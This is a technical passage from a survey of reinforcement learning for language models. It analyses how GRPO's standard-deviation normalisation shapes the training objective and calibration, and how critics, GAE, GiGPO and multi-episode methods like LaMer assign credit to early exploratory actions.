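Many recipes use groups of only 8 or 16, for which the formula is an approximation. Davis and Recht also give the exact result. Suppose $s$ of a rollout's $G-1$ siblings succeed, and let $\varphi_s$ be the advantage the rollout would get by succeeding minus the one it would get by failing. The weight on $\nabla_\theta\, p$ is the average of this difference:

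$$w_G(p) = \sum_{s=0}^{G-1}\binom{G-1}{s}p^s(1-p)^{G-1-s}\,\varphi_s.$$

In groups of two or three, $\varphi_s$ is the same for every $s$, so the division enlarges all updates equally and the objective is still the success rate. With four or more rollouts, the weight varies with $p$. With eight, it is 1.86 at $p = 0.5$ and rises to about 2.65 near 0 and 1. For a group of $G$, this end value is $\sqrt{G-1}$, which follows from a bound that Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) prove in *Prompts Live on an Arc*. The large-group weight, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

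Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a simple correction: multiply the large-group weight by

$$1-\frac{1}{8Gp(1-p)}.$$

A group of eight rollouts gets 93% of the large-group update at $p = 0.5$ but only 54% at $p = 0.05$. The correction predicts 67% at $p = 0.05$. Reaching 95% of that update takes 11 rollouts at $p = 0.5$ and 69 at $p = 0.05$.

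The shortfall is large when the success rate $p$ is near 0 or 1 because the rollouts in many groups all succeed or all fail, and such groups contribute nothing. The probability of this in a group of $G$ rollouts is $p^G + (1-p)^G$, which is 66% for eight rollouts at $p = 0.05$. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems with success rates from 64 attempts each by Llama-3.1-8B. On average, 44% of groups of eight would contribute nothing, as would 17% of groups of 64. Larger groups would hardly help with the 11% of problems that the model solved either never or every time.

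DAPO replaces groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward with groups from other prompts, which leaves the objective unchanged but uses more compute. In Okonkwo and colleagues' experiments with two maths models, this method generated 2.4 and 2.9 times as many rollouts as GRPO and raised average accuracy by 1.6 and 1.7 percentage points.

Okonkwo and colleagues' own method selects prompts by their predicted success rates before generating any answers. It needed only 1.25 times as many rollouts as GRPO and improved accuracy by about 2.8 points. But selecting prompts this way changes the objective, because a prompt sampled twice as often counts twice as much.

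### Which prompts gain weight

Published descriptions of the division's effect seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, say that dividing by the spread gives very easy and very hard questions more weight, which they call a question-level difficulty bias. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) concludes that questions the model almost always or almost never solves receive vanishing weight.

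Both are right, but they measure different things. In the simplest model of a prompt, where a single parameter sets the log odds of success, the average update has size $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with the division and $p(1-p)$ without it. Both sizes shrink to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, which is the vanishing weight. But with the division, the update at $p = 0.05$ is 44% as large as at $p = 0.5$, compared with 19% without it. Easy and hard prompts therefore have little influence in either case, but the division increases their share.

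Bay and Yearick calculated how much of the total update comes from Big-Math problems with success rates below 10% or above 90%. In the large-group limit, dividing by the group's spread raises this share from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, where many of these problems contribute nothing to the update, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, justify the extra weight by interpreting the division as an adaptive step size. In a simplified model with one correct answer per question, they prove that the success rate curves less sharply in the parameters when the reward varies less. A longer step is then safe, and dividing by a small standard deviation lengthens the step. They also prove that the division can speed up learning on average, provided that updates for different prompts don't interfere.

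Their experiments only partly support this. At 1.5 billion parameters, dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation gave better results than either not dividing or using one divisor for all prompts. At 7 billion, the three versions were statistically indistinguishable. Liu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning usually rescales advantages across a whole batch, which does not change the relative weights of prompts.

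Bay and Yearick's simulation shows a larger benefit for hard prompts. It had 6,000 artificial prompts, each with its own parameter and a starting success rate drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Part of this gap may be due to faster training, because the standard deviation of a success-or-failure reward never exceeds 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every update. Training on one simulated prompt also had no effect on the others, unlike in a real network.

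### Training without the division

Dr. GRPO removes both this division and the division by response length, which restores the average success rate as the objective. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 80 steps on GSM8K reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs with Dr. GRPO, compared with 0.526 in one run with standard GRPO. These differences are no larger than those between runs with different random seeds.

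Dividing by the standard deviation mattered more when the model had to express uncertainty. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to state its confidence as a number. Removing only this division raised the model's score for doing so by 0.06 on average across tasks.

### When one prompt hides several tasks

Davis and Recht remark that the choice of curve is "superfluous" if the model is expressive enough and training finds the best policy. The best policy under any increasing curve then succeeds with certainty on every prompt. Dividing by the spread might affect how quickly the model reaches that policy, or which prompts it learns first, but not the final result.

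This argument assumes that each prompt has a fixed set of correct answers. In agent training, the same prompt can come with different hidden tasks that call for different behaviour. Two differently worded prompts raise the same problem if the wording reveals nothing about which behaviour will work. The argument still holds if the agent can always find out which task it faces and then solve it. It fails if the agent runs out of steps, can't undo a wrong guess, or gets only noisy evidence.

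Let $z$ be the hidden task, $q(z)$ its probability and $p_z$ the agent's success rate on it. If all rollouts in a group face the same hidden task, each group's average and standard deviation depend on $p_z$. The objective for the prompt is then

$$\sum_z q(z)\,h(p_z), \qquad h(p)=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{p},$$

where $h$ is the arcsine curve scaled to run from 0 to 1. Because $h$ bends, this objective depends on how success is distributed across the hidden tasks as well as on the average.

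For example, an agent has to repair a service that has either fault A or fault B, with equal probability, and the agent has only enough steps for a few checks. It can concentrate on A or divide its checks between the two faults. The table gives success rates for an easy version of this problem and a hard one.

| Strategy | Success on A and B | Average success | Arcsine objective, large groups | Arcsine objective, groups of eight |
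| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy version, concentrated | 0.99 and 0.60 | 0.795 | 0.750 | 0.788 |
| Easy version, divided | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.705 | 0.777 |
| Hard version, concentrated | 0.01 and 0.40 | 0.205 | 0.250 | 0.212 |
| Hard version, divided | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.223 |

(In the hard version, the concentrated strategy concentrates on B.)

The strategy with the lower average success scores higher in both versions. In the easy version, raising success on A from 0.80 to 0.99 outweighs a slightly larger drop on B, because the curve is steep near 1. In the hard version, losing almost all success on A outweighs the gain on B, because the curve is steep near 0.

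Both reversals still occur with groups of eight, though by smaller margins. With groups of four, the curve is nearly straight, so the strategy with the higher average wins again.

The result also depends on how training forms the groups. If the environment draws a new hidden task for every rollout, a group mixes both faults, and each rollout succeeds with the average probability $\bar p = \sum_z q(z)\,p_z$. The objective for the prompt becomes $h(\bar p)$. Since $h$ always increases, the strategy with the higher average scores higher, at 0.705 for an average of 0.80 compared with 0.701 for 0.795. Dividing by the spread therefore doesn't change which strategy scores higher on a single prompt, although it still changes how much that prompt counts relative to others.

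### The implied prior and attitude to risk

A learner that maximises its average success weights each hidden task by its actual probability. With groups formed per hidden task, the division trains it as if the probabilities were

$$\tilde q(z) \;\propto\; \frac{q(z)}{\sqrt{p_z(1-p_z)}}.$$

This is the *implied prior*, and it changes as the policy changes. For an agent that succeeds 99% of the time on A and 60% on B, the large-group formula gives A a weight of 83%, although both faults are equally common. A small improvement on A counts about five times as much as an equal improvement on B. With groups of eight, A's weight is only 58%. For the agent that succeeds 80% of the time on both, the weights are equal at any group size.

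The bend in the curve also determines how the objective treats the risk in which hidden task the agent gets. Above a success rate of one half, the curve bends upwards, so the objective favours doing very well on some hidden tasks over doing equally well on all. In the large-group limit, success rates of 0.99 and 0.60 on two tasks count as much as 0.85 on both. Below one half, the curve bends downwards and the objective favours even success, so 0.01 and 0.40 count only as much as 0.15 on both. Luck within a task affects the objective only through $p_z$.

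The effect on what the agent should do can also be small. In the two-button problem, where testing leads to success rates of 87% with a good button and 55% with a bad one, the large-group formula raises the implied probability of a good button from 50% to 60%. If the objective is the average success rate, relying on a successful test is worthwhile when the safe button succeeds less than 82% of the time. The arcsine objective raises that threshold only to about 83%.

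These results are mathematical derivations and have not been tested experimentally. Testing them would require training the same agent on the same hidden tasks with and without the division, ideally with both ways of forming groups. The closest existing experiments are about forecasting.

### Graded scores and counts

A forecasting model outputs a probability, and the grader scores it once the outcome is known. All rollouts in a group are scored against the same outcome, so the outcome acts as a hidden task. The score depends on how close the forecast is to the outcome, so a forecast of 0.85 for something that happens earns slightly more than 0.75.

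Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, used the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome as the reward. Without the division, the best forecast under this reward is the true probability. With it, models became overconfident. For example, two rollouts in a group might forecast 0.75 and 0.85 for an event whose true probability is 0.8. If the event happens, the higher forecast scores 0.125 more, and if it doesn't, 0.511 less. On average the higher forecast scores 0.002 less, so without the division training would barely favour either one. But the division turns any difference in a group of two into advantages of +1 and −1. The higher forecast then gets +1 80% of the time and −1 the other 20%, so training pushes the forecasts up. The same happens whatever the two forecasts are, so they keep rising towards 1.

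Bereket and Leskovec observed this outcome in an artificial task with 20 categories of question. Training with GRPO led to the lowest available forecast for categories whose true probability was below 0.5 and the highest for those above it. The gap between forecasts and observed frequencies averaged 0.239 and fell to 0.002 when they removed the division. They also trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. The gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, while accuracy was nearly the same (67% and 68%). Training with PPO, which doesn't use the division, also produced well-calibrated forecasts in both tasks.

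*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. In large groups, dividing by the group's spread replaces $q(k)$, the probability of outcome $k$ given the agent's evidence, with a value proportional to $q(k)/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the rollouts' scores if $k$ happens. The implied prior above has the same form, because a success-or-failure reward on task $z$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p_z(1-p_z)}$.

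Ye and colleagues also tested the division on an agent that searches dated news before forecasting. They trained GLM-4.5-Air with groups of 16 and measured the squared error of its probabilities (the Brier score). With the Brier score as the reward, the error was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. Invalid answers could explain some of this gap, since there were 121 with the division and only 3 without it. But with a logarithmic reward, both versions gave similarly few invalid answers, and the error was still 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The division made the forecasts too extreme without significantly changing how often the most likely outcome was right. These experiments show that the division can distort how a trained model weighs possibilities it can't distinguish, but not how it affects an agent's choice of what to explore.

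The standard deviation of a success-or-failure reward depends only on the success rate, but graded scores with the same average can have very different spreads, so they generally have no equivalent of the arcsine curve. Vojnovic and Yun show that in large groups, the update increases the expected reward divided by the standard deviation of rewards under the current policy. Ye and colleagues likewise point out that the weights in their formula change with the policy, so the updates don't follow a single fixed objective.

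The division also removes the scale of the reward. Four rollouts that score 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99 get the same advantages as four that score 1, 0, 0 and 0. If all four solved the task and three lost 0.01 for being longer, that small penalty has as much influence as the difference between success and failure has in other groups. Without the penalty, the four rewards would be equal and the advantages zero, so prompts that the model has mastered train it only to produce shorter rollouts.

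Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, point out that a penalty for drifting from a reference model changes the group's standard deviation, and with it the weight on success, if training subtracts the penalty from the reward before rescaling. They therefore calculate the advantage from the success-or-failure score alone and apply the penalty afterwards.

If the reward counts successes over $n$ independent attempts in a rollout, each with success probability $p$, it has mean $np$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. The update is then $\sqrt{n}$ times the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which is the same curve as for one attempt. But an in-context learner's attempts are often not independent, because a discovery in the first can decide whether all the later ones succeed. If they all succeed or all fail together, the standard deviation is $n\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and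 the factor $\sqrt{n}$ disappears. With four attempts, raising the success rate then gets half the weight it would get with independent attempts.

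## How credit reaches early actions

Even when an objective rewards an early action, the training signal for it can be weak. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the value of a good first step becomes clear only by comparing many rollouts that began differently. A critic can credit the step as soon as the agent's expected return improves, but only if the critic's predictions are accurate.

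### One number per rollout or one per step

GRPO's advantage compares a rollout's score with its group's, so it stays the same from step to step. A critic's prediction of future return, $V(h_t)$, changes with the history $h_t$. The *temporal difference error*

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$$

measures how much the prediction rose or fell during one step, including any reward received. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), adds up these errors from step $t$ onward:

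$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves the actual return minus $V(h_t)$. At λ = 0 only the immediate change in the prediction counts. A smaller λ reduces noise but makes the estimate depend more on the critic, whose errors bias the update.

In the two-button problem with reward only for the final press, testing the unknown button leads to success 71% of the time, and playing safe does so 60% of the time. If an agent tests in half of its rollouts and uses the results well, it succeeds 65.5% of the time overall. The table compares this agent's advantages from a large group, without division by the standard deviation, with those from an exact critic at γ = 1 and λ = 0. Each rollout has its own hidden task.

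| First press, then final press | GRPO, both presses | Critic, first press | Critic, final press |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test succeeds, then success | +0.345 | +0.165 | +0.180 |
| Test succeeds, then failure | −0.655 | +0.165 | −0.820 |
| Test fails, then success | +0.345 | −0.055 | +0.400 |
| Test fails, then failure | −0.655 | −0.055 | −0.600 |
| Safe press, then success | +0.345 | −0.055 | +0.400 |
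| Safe press, then failure | −0.655 | −0.055 | −0.600 |

In the second row, the test found a promising button and the final press was unlucky. GRPO penalises both presses, while the critic penalises only the final one. Averaged over all outcomes, both methods give a test an advantage of +0.055 and a safe first press an advantage of −0.055. But the standard deviation of the test's advantage is 0.45 with GRPO and 0.11 with the critic.

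This benefit depends on the critic accurately estimating the value of each test result. If it predicts 0.655 for every result, its prediction doesn't change after the test, and at λ = 0 the test never receives any credit. With a larger λ, the final outcome contributes directly to the test's credit, with a weight of $(\gamma\lambda)^l$ if it comes $l$ steps later.

Duan and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.3 in their bandit experiments, so an outcome five pulls later had a direct weight of 0.002. Any credit for information that became useful later had to come through their critic's predictions. The critic was a recurrent network, like the policy. In the mazes they used λ = 0.99, and an outcome 50 steps later kept 37% of its weight. Along with the discount, the low λ is a possible reason why RL² fell behind the Gittins index in bandits with 500 pulls.

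### How many rollouts it takes to notice

With one pass-or-fail score per rollout, distinguishing a success rate of 0.71 from one of 0.60 takes about 290 rollouts of each kind, for 80% power at the 5% significance level. When four rollouts in a group of eight test and four play safe, the four that test succeed more often in only 49% of groups. They tie in 28% and do worse in 24%, and in that 24% the update makes testing less likely.

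The signal is even weaker while the agent is still learning. If it makes the best final choice in 20% of its runs and otherwise presses a random button, its success rate is 0.582 after a test and 0.560 after a safe press. Detecting that difference takes about 7,900 rollouts of each kind, so noise can hide the benefit of testing for a long time.

These numbers indicate how much data the training needs before the push towards testing stands out from the noise. Training can make progress with less data, because it makes many small gradient updates, and a consistent push can accumulate across them while the noise partly averages out.

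An exact critic at λ = 0 would reduce the 290 rollouts needed to about 8. But the critic first has to learn that the agent succeeds 82% of the time after a successful test and 60% after a failed one, which takes about 63 rollouts of each kind by the same standard. It can learn these rates from rollouts across many updates, whereas a group average uses only the rollouts in its own group.

Longer rollouts make the problem worse. All tokens share the same weights, so a lucky success in a rollout of 10,000 tokens reinforces 10,000 choices, most of which had nothing to do with the result. The useful signal about an early query is mixed with the updates from all the other choices.

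### A discount with one factor missing

Classic meta-RL also discounted rewards inside its estimator, which changes what training optimises in a way that its papers don't mention. The correct gradient of a discounted objective is

$$\nabla J_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, Q_\gamma(h_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right],$$

where $Q_\gamma(h_t,a_t)$ is the expected discounted return after taking action $a_t$. The discount appears twice here. Inside $Q_\gamma$ it shrinks rewards that arrive long after the action. The outer factor $\gamma^t$ also shrinks the weight of actions that come late in the run, since their consequences are far from the start.

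The usual update leaves out the outer factor. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) proves that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. Its counterexample is an agent that makes two successive choices and earns 1 only if both are right. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the right choices, each with its own parameter. Both the discounted and the undiscounted return are proportional to $p_1p_2$. The usual update credits the first choice with $\gamma$ and the second with 1, so it uses the derivative of $\gamma p_1p_2$ for the first parameter and the derivative of $p_1p_2$ for the second.

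No function has both slopes if γ is below 1. Differentiating any smooth function with respect to the first parameter and then the second gives the same result as the reverse order, but here the two results differ by a factor of γ everywhere. With γ = 1 they agree, and the update is the ordinary gradient of the success rate.

The mismatch is harmless in this example, because for any γ above 0 both slopes still point towards more success. Nota and Thomas also give an example where it does harm. An agent with γ = 0 uses the same probability $p$ of picking option A at two successive choices. At the first choice, A gives +1 and B gives −1. At the second, A gives −2 and then +100, while B gives +2 and then −100. The correct gradient ignores the second choice, because its outer factor is 0, so the agent learns to pick A. The usual update counts the immediate rewards of both choices equally. Those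 at the second choice are larger, so the agent learns to pick B, which is the worst policy with or without a discount. They say similar examples exist at γ = 0.99 or higher when the task is long enough.

They reviewed all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular code library and found that every one omits the outer factor, though only one of the eight papers mentions this. The eight include TRPO, which Duan and colleagues used, and A3C, whose advantage actor-critic method Wang and colleagues used. The theorem covers only the plain update with exact values, not TRPO's natural-gradient step or the surrogate that PPO maximises on a fixed batch. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that RL² training followed no objective, but one can't assume that the training followed the discounted objective in the RL² paper.

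In a bandit with 500 pulls and γ = 0.99, the correct gradient would multiply the term for the decision at pull 400 by an outer factor of about 0.02, but the usual update gives it full weight. The usual update therefore trains each decision mainly on rewards from about the next 100 pulls, whereas the correct gradient would concentrate training on the first 100 pulls of the trial. As a result, late decisions get much more training than the stated objective implies. The outer factor is 1 at the first pull, so leaving it out gives exploration at the start no more credit for rewards beyond the effective horizon.

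*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual policy gradient update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. This view fits Wang and colleagues' stated aim of maximising the sum of rewards better than it fits the objective in RL². On this reading, the discount mainly reduces noise.

A terminal reward with γ = 1 avoids the problem because both discounts equal 1. The problem returns when developers discount the credit of individual steps, as Moonshot AI does for Kimi-Researcher.

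### GRPO on classic control tasks

In *Learning Without Critics?*, De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with PPO outside language modelling. They trained small networks on five standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a jointed arm (Acrobot), driving a car out of a valley (MountainCarContinuous), and making two simulated robots run or walk (HalfCheetah and Humanoid). They ran each configuration ten times, for a million steps each.

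PPO with a critic clearly outperformed every method without one, except on CartPole, where it often reached the maximum score of 500 and then collapsed. De Oliveira and colleagues think better tuning might have prevented the collapse. GRPO did about as well as a method that subtracts a simple batch average.

They also varied GRPO's discount. A factor of 0.99 usually worked best, but HalfCheetah needed about 0.9, and no critic-free method learned it without a discount. HalfCheetah is the only one of the five tasks whose episodes always run to full length, so one score has to cover hundreds of movements whose effects are mostly short-lived. In the other four, whether an episode ends early already separates success from failure.

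The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critic, because PPO used γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95 and segments of 128 steps, while the other methods used γ = 1 and whole episodes. Unlike the groups in language-model training, the groups here combined episodes from parallel environments with different random starting states, so a rollout could beat the group average because it had an easier start. This may explain why groups of 8 generally did better than groups of 16, 32 or 64, even after the same number of updates. The results show that one score per episode can be too little feedback for long control tasks, but they are weaker evidence about training with a shared prompt, a single final reward and a pretrained model.

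### Rollouts that share a beginning

GRPO gives early tokens some credit of their own when rollouts in a group begin with the same tokens. Sullivan and Koller (2025) proved in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO is equivalent to training with a *process reward model*, which scores intermediate steps. The score of a shared beginning is the average reward of the rollouts that contain it.

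The proof regroups the terms of the update. Suppose three of six rollouts begin with the tokens JKL and score 1, 0 and 0, while the other three score 0.5 each. The three JKL rollouts update the same token probabilities in the same contexts, so their advantages add up. The average reward is 0.33 for the JKL rollouts and 0.42 for the whole group, so JKL gets an average advantage of −0.22 even though the best rollout begins with it. After the rollouts diverge, each token gets the advantage of its own branch.

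The equivalence requires a single update per batch and a loss that weights all tokens equally. It adds no information to GRPO, because the update is the same either way. In the two-button problem, it only means that GRPO estimates the value of testing from the average score of the rollouts that tested.

Sullivan and Koller then checked how often rollouts in the same group share a beginning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and 99.8% of groups of six rollouts contained a non-trivial shared beginning, as did every group of 36. A group counts even if only two rollouts share a single token that the others don't. The shared proportion of each rollout grew as training went on and the model's answers became more alike. In agent training, two rollouts that phrase their first thought differently have almost no shared beginning, even if they then run the same command.

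Sullivan and Koller see a flaw in how GRPO treats these beginnings. A shared beginning gets one push per rollout that contains it, so three rollouts triple the push against JKL. Their remedy, λ-GRPO, divides each token's term by the number of rollouts that share it. (This λ is unrelated to the one in GAE.)

One experiment compared GRPO with λ-GRPO on a small tree with four left-or-right choices. One path earned a reward of 1. In the hardest version for GRPO, every other path with the same first choice earned −1, and the remaining paths earned 0.7. At the end of training, GRPO never took the best path in any of five runs, while λ-GRPO took it 75% of the time. The problem resembles early exploration, because the best first step usually leads to failure until the agent has learned what to do next.

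But GRPO's update to the first step agrees with the exact gradient here. If the model chooses left and right equally often, the correct first choice earns −0.75 on average and the other earns 0.7, so the exact gradient also pushes towards the other. The count that λ-GRPO removes reflects how likely the current policy is to make each choice, so removing it departs from the gradient of the expected score, which helps in this case. On mathematics benchmarks, λ-GRPO outperformed GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons across two small models, and it reached its best validation accuracy in fewer than half as many steps on average.

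Unequal weights can also distort the credit for a shared beginning. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) points out that if all rollouts in a group begin identically, the shared tokens should receive no net update, because the group's advantages sum to zero. This is correct because the group contains no evidence about what would have happened after a different beginning. But if training divides each rollout's advantage by its length, the updates to the shared tokens may not cancel when the rollouts differ in length.

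Suppose four coding rollouts all start by running the test suite. One succeeds, with an advantage of +1.73, and three fail, with −0.58 each. If the success takes 1,000 tokens and each failure 5,000, averaging over each rollout's tokens gives the success five times as much weight per token as each failure, so training makes running the tests more likely. If the lengths are swapped, training makes it less likely by the same amount. The change depends on how long the rollouts are, not on whether running the tests was useful. Where longer investigation tends to succeed, averaging therefore penalises the shared step that began it. Dividing by a constant instead of each rollout's length removes this effect.

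### Comparing actions taken in the same state

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method designed to assign finer credit without a critic or extra rollouts. GiGPO finds moments when the environment was in the same state, such as the same web page, and compares the actions taken there. LaMer, a method for training over several episodes, also uses GiGPO.

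GiGPO starts with the usual group advantage $A^E$ for the whole rollout. It then computes the discounted return from each step onward and puts steps at the same state into smaller groups. To get a step advantage $A^S$, it subtracts the group's average return from each step's return and optionally divides by the standard deviation. The total advantage is $A^E + \omega A^S$, and Feng and colleagues set ω to 1.

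"Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training" illustrates the effect of discounting with an online shop. One agent opens the second item on a results page, which is wrong, then goes back, opens the first item and buys it. Another agent clicks "next page" on the same results page and fails. If γ is 0.95 and each click is one step, the returns are 0.95 for opening the right item, 0.86 for opening the wrong one and 0 for the next page. GiGPO can rank these three actions because they were all taken on the same page. Without the discount, both item clicks would have a return of 1.

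Here the discount penalises a check that may have been useful, since the agent may have learned that the item was wrong by opening it. The discount similarly penalises any discovery that delays success, even though the reward for the whole rollout is undiscounted. The average for the page also includes the same agent's second click, whose return depends partly on the first. The proof that baselines are unbiased doesn't cover this case.

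An environment state also leaves out what the agent has learned. *Self-Credit* (2026) defines an agent's state as the original query plus its whole history of thoughts, actions and observations, so two agents on the same page are in different states if only one has read the reviews. GiGPO still compares them, using one agent's result as a baseline for the other. This adds noise rather than bias, but it can't separate the effect of a click from the effect of what the agent had already read. Matching the full history would solve this, but then almost no states would repeat.

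Feng and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks with up to 50 steps, and WebShop, a simulated store. They used groups of eight rollouts. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with a critic | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
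| RLOO | 69.7 | 52.1 | 75.5 | 65.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, with standard deviation | 86.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| GiGPO, without | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

GiGPO beat GRPO by 7 to 14 percentage points, and removing either level of comparison lowered its success rate. The extra calculation added about half a second to each six-minute iteration. PPO, which uses a critic, did slightly better than GRPO with the larger model but did badly with the smaller one.

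These environments suit GiGPO well. More than 65% of the step groups in ALFWorld contained at least two steps, partly because untrained agents repeat themselves and walk in loops. A coding agent changes files in many different ways, so exact matches between states should be rarer, and with no matches GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off between credit for whole episodes, which is coarse, and credit for individual steps, which is noisy. Its method combines the two and adjusts the mixture at each step according to how improbable the model's own response was. It had the highest average success of the methods compared on both ALFWorld and WebShop.

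### Critics and turn-level credit in 2026

Whether a critic is worth using depends largely on how many rollouts each update uses. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared PPO and GRPO on control tasks and in two language-model settings, one of which involved training agents to work in a terminal. PPO generally performed better with small batches. With larger batches, GRPO often outperformed the versions of PPO that relied heavily on the critic's predictions, and it matched those that relied on them lightly.

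One would expect this pattern, because more rollouts reduce the noise in GRPO's scores but don't remove the bias from a critic's wrong predictions. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up when tasks were longer and more complex. The evidence for the effect of length alone comes from the control experiments, because the two language-model settings differed in several other ways.

Larger batches are expensive for agents. Generating rollouts took about 80% of GRPO's estimated GPU time in the terminal experiments, not counting sandboxes, paid tools or models acting as judges. A critic that helps the agent learn more from each rollout can therefore save money, even though it needs its own memory and computation.

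*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) avoids one source of bias by training its critic on final outcomes instead of the critic's own later predictions. It also aligns the policy's updates with whole turns. Late in training, its critic explained more of the variation in outcomes than PPO's did, although both critics had the same training target. But each critic was judged on rollouts from its own policy, with one run per model size, so the rollouts may have been easier to predict without the critic being any better.

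*TRACE* (2026) gives credit to individual turns without training a critic. After each tool call, a frozen copy of a language model estimates the probability of the known correct answer. If a search finds a document that makes the answer more probable, the search gets positive credit immediately, even if the agent later makes a mistake. The method adds this credit to the usual GRPO advantage, so the final answer still matters.

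On four benchmarks for search agents, *TRACE* raised the average score from 29.5 with GRPO to 34.0 for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 32.5 to 38.1 for a 30-billion-parameter one. It beat GRPO on every benchmark at both sizes. Of these methods, it rewards early information gathering most directly, because it credits a query for what the query reveals. However, it needs a short correct answer known in advance. It also measures information by what helps the frozen model, which may differ from what helps the agent, and a search that only rules out a wrong lead may receive little credit. For long or open-ended outputs, such as a repaired codebase or a research report, the method would need another way to estimate progress.

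## Multi-episode training of language models

A language model can attempt the same task several times within one rollout, with its earlier attempts still in its context, just as the RL² agent played several episodes in one maze. Since 2025, several research groups have trained models on such trials, but they have based the reward on different things, such as the first success, the last attempt or the total number of successes. These rewards differ in whether they encourage the agent to explore.

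### Which attempts count

In this version of the two-button problem, each press is a separate attempt and each trial has two attempts. A first press succeeds half the time on the unknown button and 60% of the time on the safe one. The returns for the first two rewards in the table are the same as before.

| What earns reward | Test first | Safe first | When testing is better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
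| Final attempt only | 0.71 | 0.60 | Always |
| Every success, no discount | 1.21 | 1.20 | Always, but barely |
| First success, after which the trial stops | 0.5 + 0.3γ | 0.6 + 0.24γ | Never |

If the trial stops at the first success, a successful test ends it before the agent can use the result. After a failed test, the agent presses the safe button, as it would have done without testing. The test therefore provides no useful information, and it succeeds less often than a safe press. Even at γ = 1, testing first gives an 80% chance of at least one success, compared with 84% for two safe presses.

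Even if a rollout stops at the first success, the agent can still benefit from exploration that helps it succeed after a failure. Suppose an agent that spends its first episode mapping a maze always fails that episode but succeeds in the second with probability 0.9. If it instead heads straight for the target in both episodes, it has an independent 0.5 chance of success in each. Mapping returns 0.9γ and the direct approach returns 0.5 + 0.25γ, so mapping is better if γ exceeds about 0.77. An undiscounted count of successes favours the direct approach, by 1.0 to 0.9. Which reward encourages more exploration therefore depends on whether the agent learns more from its failures or its successes.

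### Stopping at the first success

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains agents with LaMer, a method that gives the model up to three episodes on a task and ends the trial when one succeeds. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and starts again from the same initial state, with its earlier episodes and reflections in context. Training credits each reflection with the reward from the next episode.

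An action at step $t$ of episode $n$ gets the return

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m>n} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)},$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the ordinary discounted return from that step to the end of the episode, and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is the *cross-episode discount factor*. A success earns 10 and a failure 0. Apart from the factor of 10 and the discount within episodes, a successful trial therefore returns $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ raised to the number of failed episodes. At the default of 0.6, success on the first, second or third attempt counts for 1, 0.6 or 0.36.

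Jiang and colleagues say that a larger cross-episode discount factor encourages more exploration in early episodes. This is true in the maze example, but no discount factor makes testing worthwhile in the two-button problem.

LaMer's update, like the usual update in classic meta-RL, omits the outer discount factor, which is $\gamma_{\text{traj}}^n$ for episode $n$ (counting from zero). Decisions in the third episode therefore get full weight instead of 36%.

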